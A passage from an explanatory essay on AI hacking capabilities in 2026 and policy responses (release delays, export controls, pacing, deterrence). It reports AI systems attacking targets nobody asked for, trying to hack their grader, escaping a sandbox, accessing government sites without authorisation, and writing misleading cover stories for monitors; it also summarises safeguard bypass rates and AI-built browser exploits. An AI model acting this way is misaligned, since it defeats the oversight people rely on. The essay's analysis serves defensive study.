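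By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Including less serious flaws, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 reports to 281 projects and only 97 confirmed repairs, or about 6%. Schneier finds it strange that almost nothing had been repaired, and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

Part of the explanation is the convention that whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch is available, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic's count came only 45 days after it announced the programme, and may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But Anthropic also says that some maintainers couldn't keep up and asked it to report flaws more slowly, and that it had another 827 confirmed flaws waiting to be reported.

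The head start was easily long enough to fix a single flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and adding 45 days for users to install the patch gives 59 days. At that pace, if a flaw was reported by 30 June, users could have installed the patch before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

Maintainers had too many flaws to fix quickly. To repair all 3,900 within 143 days, they would have needed to fix about 27 a day. At the pace of the first six weeks, the work would have taken more than six years. That pace is surely too low an estimate, since patches arrive some time after reports, but even at five times the pace the work would have taken more than a year.

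Companies patched flaws faster when they could repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Not having to persuade a volunteer to do the work seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

### The order of 12 June

Partway through the head start, the US government cut many defenders off from the newest models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the American law firm Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented and says the requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the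 letter, but Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get round the models' safeguards.

Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had about 100 American organisations, largely from Project Glasswing, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. On 30 June, the department dropped the controls on both models, and Fortune reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

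Four days after the order, on 16 June, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. SecureWorld concluded that the restrictions had failed, because an open model now found bugs as well as Mythos did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models and cost about half as much to run.

GLM-5.2 didn't make it pointless to restrict Mythos. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, the older model with which Mozilla had found far fewer flaws than with Mythos. An open model can match Mythos in some bug-finding tests and still be much worse at turning bugs into attacks.

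The order was still a poor use of the head start. Organisations that relied on Mythos 5 lost access for about two weeks, a tenth of the 143 days, and Fable 5's customers lost access for longer. Attackers who had got round the safeguards lost access too, but they could still download GLM-5.2 because the order applied to only one company.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios reported Z.AI's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

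Four groups then tested it, and all found a large advance over earlier open models:

- **CAISI** published its assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
- **Anthropic** tested the safeguards as well as the hacking ability. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.
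- **Irregular** published its results in late October. GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, and its three successes out of 13 were the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.
- **Japan's AI Safety Institute** found on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

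Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers think Z.AI's model is dangerous. Anthropic's finding about safeguards also matters less than it may seem, because weak safeguards mainly help people who rent the model and lack the skill or the machines to train it to stop refusing.

Irregular found a reason to be cautious about tests of bug-finding. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had relied partly on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what the testers changed. Memory would help much less with a flaw that had always been in the code, or with private software the model had never seen, such as a hospital's. Irregular had noticed the same behaviour in closed models.

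### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

A test on current software avoids that problem. In Ament, Edelman and Barry's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), a team at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the *patch gap*, the time between when a developer publishes a fix in its code and when users receive it. A published fix shows a careful reader where the flaw is, and users remain vulnerable until they get the update.

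The team tested GLM-5.3 against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, and each attack could have stolen a file from the computer of someone who merely visited a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

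A gang starting from nothing would pay more. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. The most recent attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should be harder.

GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, even after the team spent about another $100,000. The team doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a newer model might work. But the failure suggests that attackers with this model can't break into whatever program they choose.

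None of the companies that provided GLM-5.3 to the team, including Z.AI, refused or stopped the work. Ament and colleagues had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim.

The result is especially discouraging because Mozilla had used the head start so well. It repaired hundreds of flaws in April, which presumably made Firefox safer against anyone looking for the same ones, but it warned that it had not found them all. Every later repair opened another patch gap, and defenders publish more of these clues as they repair more flaws.

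Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week, which helps but may not be enough. If Mozilla publishes a repair just after a weekly update, users may wait seven days for it, and GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an attack. Ament and colleagues recommend moving repairs to users faster and keeping them secret until they are ready to ship, though secrecy is awkward for a project that develops its code in public.

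### Attacks since the release

By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco's source for this is Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models.

Lambert's observation is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it supports little beyond that. Five or six weeks is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for someone to discover it. Investigators also often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially when a gang runs the model on its own machines. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy is what makes open models so useful to criminals. Saxe thinks these models could change how criminals do many tasks, including finding new flaws.

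Some attacks with AI agents came before GLM-5.3. In August, just before Z.AI announced the model, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. The campaign against the PaperCut printing software used flaws that were already public. Criminals who can still easily break into unpatched systems with older tools have little reason to pay for a more capable model, which may partly explain any absence of attacks using GLM-5.3.

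### Whether small defenders need open models

Z.AI defended the release by arguing that defenders need such a model too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", the company wrote, calling GLM-5.3 an open shield. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and released a scanning service called OpenVuln. A company can also run an open model without sending its code to anyone else, and an open model costs less to use, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes.

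The events of the summer support much of this. Even after its expansion, Project Glasswing covered only about 200 organisations, while there are many thousands of hospitals. The June order showed that a defender outside the United States could lose access to a closed model overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. When American models' safeguards stopped Hugging Face from analysing its intruder in July, the company could use GLM-5.2 instead.

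The counterargument is that an open model helps small defenders find flaws, but they mostly lack the ability to repair them. A hospital that finds a flaw in its records system usually has to wait for the software company to fix it, while a gang with the same model can use the flaw the same day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also warned publicly about open models with such skills, three days after Z.AI's announcement. OpenAI, however, sells a closed alternative, as does Anthropic.

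Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different defenders. GLM-5.3 is valuable to a small software company or volunteer project that writes its own code, and to a security team dealing with an intruder. It does little for a hospital that only buys software, unless the hospital's suppliers use it.

A longer delay would have kept most of these benefits while giving defenders more time. A patch for a serious flaw takes two weeks to write on average, which leaves no time to install it. If Z.AI had waited two months, patches could have protected users from the flaws that its partners reported at the start. The partners could have kept using the model in the meantime, and Z.AI could have admitted more of them.

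### Whether the delay was long enough

The delay was long enough for organisations that write their own software, have engineers to repair it and can update their users automatically. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws within weeks of getting Mythos Preview, and other large companies reported similar increases in repairs. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, released over five times as many patches as usual. Months before GLM-5.3 was available, these companies had finished repairing the flaws they found.

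The lead was almost certainly too short for the open-source projects as a whole. At five times the early pace, they would have needed more than a year to fix the serious flaws that Anthropic had found by May, and the scan was still going on. A remaining flaw won't necessarily cause serious harm, though. Mozilla notes that an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to compromise a browser, and GLM-5.3 may not find all the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

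Hospitals had the least time because they had to wait for suppliers to finish each patch, then test it before installing it. Some of their older equipment may never get a patch. Resilience measures such as extra login checks were available to hospitals in April and did not depend on Mythos.

Lawfare published an argument that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors, which it calls "an unwinnable battle", and should improve cybersecurity instead. This seems right if the goal is to deny attackers hacking ability permanently. But temporary denial helped defenders in 2026, because they were the first to learn of thousands of flaws that a criminal might have found in April, and many had been repaired by August.

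More delay would have helped the open-source projects only slowly. At the pace of the first six weeks, maintainers would have fixed roughly 50 more serious flaws in another month of secrecy. More people to check reports and write patches would probably have helped more, and Anthropic had started to support a foundation that helps maintainers with that work.

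## Whether staying ahead means building the AI one meant to deny

Defenders had a head start in 2026 only because Anthropic had built a better hacking model than any criminal could get. If somebody had stolen Claude Mythos Preview in April, gangs would have had in spring what they otherwise had to wait for until late August. A common objection to outmatching generalises from this:

1. To beat an unrestricted AI, a defender needs an AI that is at least as capable.
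2. Any AI that capable is dangerous if someone steals it, if someone misuses it, or if it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.
3. Outmatching therefore creates the danger that denial is supposed to prevent.

The objection is weak against a defender who only matches criminals, because the criminals already have the dangerous capability. But a defender who wants to stay ahead has to build each new capability before anyone else does, so for some months the defender's own AI is the most dangerous in the world.

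### Whether defence needs an equally capable AI

Many useful defences, such as offline backups, DNA screening and programs that check proofs, are far less capable than the AI they protect against, and a thief would gain little by stealing them. But screening and proof-checking work because people can specify in advance what to look for, which isn't possible with an intruder who changes tactics during an attack.

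A defender could also run many more models than an attacker. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at nine times China's, somewhat above the estimates given earlier. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough for several defenders against every attacker. If each country used an amount of compute equal to half of China's total for research, the United States would have (9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 17 times as much left as China for running AI.

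Running more copies of the defender's model helps less if that model is weaker than the attacker's, because all the copies may miss the same intrusions. Suppose one copy detects 20% of intrusions. If each copy has an independent 20% chance of detecting any given intrusion, ten copies together detect about 89%. But if the other 80% use tricks the model can't recognise, ten copies still detect only 20%.

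Yudkowsky would reject all such substitutes, because he thinks no AI weak enough to be safe is strong enough for a pivotal act. His claim is most plausible if that act has to succeed against the will of governments, because that would take an extremely capable AI.

Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, replied in 2022 that no single act has to be decisive. Aligned systems can do a lot of good by helping with alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow. Protecting a hospital is also a much smaller task than the one Yudkowsky describes, and an older public model can help with such work, as one did at Mozilla.

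Yudkowsky could answer that such help lasts only until someone builds an AI far more capable than all the modest ones. This objection is serious if capability jumps suddenly, but weaker if defenders have time with each generation of models to prepare for the next.

### Capability without willingness

The main reply to the claim that every highly capable AI is dangerous is that an AI that can break into hospitals is a threat only if it is willing to do so or somebody can make it willing. Similarly, hospitals employ pharmacists even though a pharmacist knows how to poison every patient in the building.

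The reply doesn't work against theft, because a thief can train away the refusals. It works somewhat better against misuse by customers, because the company can still cut off their access. It would work completely against misalignment if developers could reliably train an AI to accept limits, but the events of 2026 suggest that they can't yet.

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the damage was small only because the agents' capabilities were limited. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei competes with OpenAI, but he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

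Willingness is also harder to test than capability. A model can prove that it is able to break into a network by doing so in a test, but if it behaves well in many tests, it may have recognised them as tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites insiders who say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

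### How a lead can undermine itself

A stronger model is a more valuable target for thieves. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close it overnight by stealing weights, distilling models or copying research secrets. Building faster doesn't solve this. Suppose attackers get each capability by copying it, eight months after the leader has it. If the leader reaches a capability six months sooner, so do attackers. The leader's head start is still eight months, but a hospital that is slowly replacing its old equipment has six months less to finish before attackers have the capability.

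A lead also gives rivals a reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state rushing for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it could let the state dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a motive to speed up their own work or sabotage the leader's, and both responses leave the leader less time for safety.

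Companies face a milder version of this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of setting an example that other companies will want to follow. He says this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both. Since Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, speeding up the race to superintelligence in order to spread them looks like a bad trade.

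It is hard to judge how much one country's lead in AI causes others to race. Chinese companies would want better models even if no American company were ahead, because better models bring in customers. But talk of dominance probably makes the race worse. Anthropic has urged the United States to "lock in" its lead over China by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, and some people in Beijing have probably taken that as a reason to race harder.

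### Seeing the threat first

The opposing case is that defenders can't prepare for a danger they don't know about, and that building the next generation of AI is the surest way to find out what it can do. The best evidence for this comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

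The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was almost the best time for AI to be finding flaws in cryptography. The internet is moving to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, and experts are still choosing among the candidates. A flaw that AI finds now can rule out a candidate before anyone depends on it.

Anthropic (2026) then disclosed more alarming findings in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Tests of unreleased models had led each of them, independently, to flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies reported them to the US government and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the official American post-quantum standards.

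The companies write that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research. Since two companies found weaknesses independently within months, a third with a similar model could probably find some too. If a hostile developer had found them first, defenders might have learned of the problem from an attack.

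But the findings also support the objection to outmatching. Two companies now hold knowledge that an attacker would want and that may be far easier to steal than a model's weights. They have responded with denial measures, restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models, withholding their methods, and starting to strengthen safeguards so that their models don't help anyone attack widely used cryptography. Other researchers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

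The defence also didn't depend on the discovery. The post-quantum standards already existed because of the threat from quantum computers, and a worried enough government could have sped up the switch to them without any help from AI. The new models provided a valuable reason to hurry, but the protection comes from mathematics that works equally well however capable the attacker's AI becomes.

It is also unclear whether the warning came early enough. The end of June 2027 is almost seven months after the statement, which is about the longest lag AISI measured between closed and open models in hacking. Attackers will probably have to wait longer than that, since the models that found the weaknesses are still unreleased. But Anthropic and OpenAI have more money and engineers than almost anyone else who has to make the switch, and a hospital that depends on its suppliers will surely take longer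 than they will.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how serious the problem is. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the companies tried to calm people down. Even published findings can take expertise to check. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for a complete attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it works, while a subtle improvement like the one on AES is much harder to verify.

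The cryptography findings are a good reason to let a few well-guarded laboratories build capable models and use them to look for weaknesses. They don't show that anyone has to sell those models or build them as fast as possible.

### Models that may be too dangerous to release

By autumn 2026, the leading companies faced this dilemma in practice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it. On 1 September the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

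Later that month OpenAI paused training again after its agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. On 28 September OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Training resumed on 1 October.

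In November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. These sources are anonymous, so it's hard to know how many of their colleagues agree, but the worry clearly extends beyond a few people. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

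Keeping the strongest models for internal use, an option under debate, would end misuse by customers and make distillation much harder. It wouldn't stop theft, and it would do little about misalignment, since an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding the models would also leave hospitals with weaker tools and give a few executives exclusive access that could help someone seize power.

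Stopping training would prevent the danger from a company's own future models, but it would also end the early warnings, and other developers might continue training. Letting vetted defenders use a model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, keeps some of the benefit and adds less risk than a public release, but somebody still has to build the model first.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

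In September Amodei proposed what he calls *pacing*, a course between stopping and racing. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and let outsiders confirm that they had. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and speed limits, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

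Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He writes that today's models are different, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, alignment research depends on building somewhat dangerous systems, but it does not require building ever more dangerous ones without a break.

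His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

Amodei rejects a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so he wants to slow AI development in China as well as at home. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. According to Rhodium Group, the logic is that if AI is dangerous enough to need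 speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Denying China chips would then allow the United States to develop AI more cautiously.

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. At that speed, it could make up for a six-month pause in under seven months. But if American research is already that much faster, the lead should be growing quickly, and it hasn't obviously done so. Copying may be cancelling out much of the advantage. Parrack would use the time gained by pacing to improve security, which addresses this problem.

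### What the critics answer

The critics disagree about whether a US slowdown would help China. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that it would. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit.

Which of them is right depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. Call that share *s*, and suppose that American developers pause for *d* months. Chinese developers then reach later capabilities about *s* × *d* months later than they otherwise would, and the American lead shrinks by (1 − *s*) × *d* months. With a lead of eight months and a pause of six:

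| Share of Chinese progress that relies on American models | Delay to Chinese models | American lead after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 2 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 5 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 8 months |

Nobody has measured *s*. The accusations of large-scale distillation suggest that it is well above zero, and better defences against distillation would lower it. A company that protects its models better therefore keeps more of its lead while it is working, but loses more of it if it pauses.

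Chinese commentators object to combining cooperation with containment. In the reactions that Stan collects, China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. This is a problem for the plan, because the chip controls that make pacing feasible may also make the final agreement harder to get. Amodei's defenders could reply that China has less reason to negotiate if it expects to catch up anyway.

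Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a lead would be worth having, and questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the leading company. The November essay partly meets Karpf's objection, because it calls for laws and would let the government block dangerous models.

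Others think the plan is much too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic has also put off one large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this adds a delay of two or three days. These estimates are all very uncertain, but the delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

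Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. He disagrees with Amodei largely because of how long he expects it to take to learn to build very capable AI safely. If a year or two is enough, the United States might gain that time through chip controls, better security and moderate limits at home. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, neither country could plausibly have a long enough lead, and safety depends on an agreement between them.

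## Denial at the frontier, resilience for what has spread

While a government waits for an international agreement, it still has to decide how to handle the new models that laboratories finish. Most serious proposals combine denial and resilience. Under these proposals, developers restrict the newest capabilities for as long as is practical and give defenders early access, while everyone plans as though attackers already have all older capabilities.

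Open models have recently trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, so in December 2026 a cautious hospital should assume that a gang can do whatever the best closed models could do in August. The hospital can use the newest models to prepare for what the gang will have by spring.

Supporters of a combined strategy disagree about how long the restrictions should last and what to do about rival states.

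### Deterring states and denying everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues would indefinitely deny unrestricted AI to small groups and pariah states, and rely on *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) among great powers. MAIM is a form of deterrence in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that could let it dominate them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if only one state had AI far better than human scientists, it might quickly invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't trust a promise not to build them, so they would have a strong motive to stop the project early. They would also have the means, because frontier data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of chips is fragile. A state that knows this should hesitate to start such a project.

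Rivals would escalate in steps, so that each step serves as a warning of the next. The main red line is an *intelligence recursion*, meaning full recursive self-improvement.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because inspectors knew less about the programme after the bombing, and Iran, unlike China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

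Several RAND researchers object, in Hendrycks and Khoja's account, that sabotage costs a state about as much as stopping voluntarily, because it loses the project either way. Let V be the value of winning, *s* the chance that rivals stop the project, and *c* any extra cost of being stopped. The threat deters a state that weighs only these things if

s × c > (1 − s) × V.

If *c* is zero, the threat never deters. If rivals succeed 80% of the time, it deters only if *c* exceeds a quarter of V, which is a lot when the prize is world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that the threat is useful even if it only slows the state down.

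Other critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that it isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably see each other's progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also expects MAIM to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it shows only that MAIM may be better than an uncontrolled race.

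The two halves of the plan also conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security has to be strong enough to keep small groups from getting models, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other. That is roughly SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale. But a spy who can reach a training run to corrupt it may also be able to copy the model.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects the deterrence to be temporary because chips and methods keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will last some years, until states can verify an agreement.

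### A short delay, or resilience first

Toner would use a delay of a year or two in open releases to make the preparations described earlier, plan economic recovery after a major cyberattack, and develop medicines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine.

Even this modest delay of a year is longer than the five months developers have recently managed for hacking capabilities. To reach a year, every capable developer would have to withhold its weights for another seven months, including Chinese companies that see open release as a commercial advantage. If they refuse, Toner's strategy would effectively rely on resilience alone, with little time to build it.

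In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience first and treat strict nonproliferation as a last resort with major drawbacks. They leave room for some restrictions. They consider export controls on chips a modest step and think limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

Their main precedent is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems.

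Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough. When the first internet worms spread, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also concede that the US government is notoriously bad at the kind of cooperation resilience requires, which counts against relying on it.

All three groups could agree to keep the next hacking model private for some months while defenders use it to find and repair flaws. They would disagree if those months ran out before hospitals were ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would try to prolong the restriction, Toner would expect it to lapse, and Kapoor and Narayanan would say that nobody should have relied on it.

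### What triggers a restriction and what ends it

A developer needs a rule for deciding which models to restrict. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such commitments are voluntary. A typical framework sets a *capability threshold*, such as giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, and lists the precautions that apply once a model reaches it.

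A lot depends on whether developers restrict a model until tests clear it or only once tests show it is dangerous. In 2025 several companies took the first approach, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. This approach is slower and will sometimes restrict models unnecessarily, but it is safer now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

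Once a model crosses the threshold, a *staged release* can widen access from the developer's staff to vetted defenders, then to the public with safeguards, and finally to anyone who wants the weights. The developer can reverse every stage except the last.

A rule for lifting the restriction can compare its costs and benefits. Let *h* be the harm per month that attackers would do with the capability, *p* the probability that they can't get it elsewhere, and *c* the monthly benefit that honest users lose. The restriction is worth keeping while

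p × h > c.

If *h* is three times *c*, the restriction should end when *p* falls below one third. With five holders and a 10% yearly risk of a leak at each, that takes about two years. If someone publishes an equally capable open model, *p* drops to nearly zero at once.

Companies may not follow such a rule closely. In October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) stated that the company's generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work. Those models may be better at hacking than GLM-5.3, in which case the block still kept some capability from attackers. But for work that GLM-5.3 does equally well, the block probably hindered honest users more than criminals.

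Publishing weights calls for a stricter rule. The benefits have to exceed the harm over all the years people will use and improve the model.

### Who gets the model first

*Differential access* means giving defenders as large an advantage in AI over attackers as possible. Ee and Kraprayoon, who wrote *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), introduced the term in an earlier report. A developer can promote weak capabilities to everybody, offer stronger ones to vetted users, and reserve the most dangerous for a handful. A trusted team can still use the most restricted model to test a hospital's defences without giving the hospital access to it.

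OpenAI and Anthropic started from different ends of this range. In April 2026 OpenAI added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and users who passed the strictest checks got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. OpenAI followed it in May with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic began with Project Glasswing's short list and adopted tiers of its own in October, which Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes:

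- **Defense** covers work such as responding to intrusions and analysing malicious software. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and established researchers can apply.
- **Red Team** adds authorised practice attacks, and only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized** has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

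The Defense tier covers the kind of work that American models had refused to do for Hugging Face in July. It helps only defenders that have already joined, so a hospital should apply before an intruder gets in.

Most hospitals could do little with direct access. Ee and Kraprayoon call them *trailing-edge organisations*, meaning they run important systems with old equipment and too few security staff. Obscurity used to protect them, since skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 finding that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. Epoch AI's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours, though the model had a published fix to help it find the flaw.

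Ee and Kraprayoon argue that these organisations need something like the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. The government would choose whom to help first, pay to turn models into tools that work inside a hospital or water utility, and send engineers to install them.

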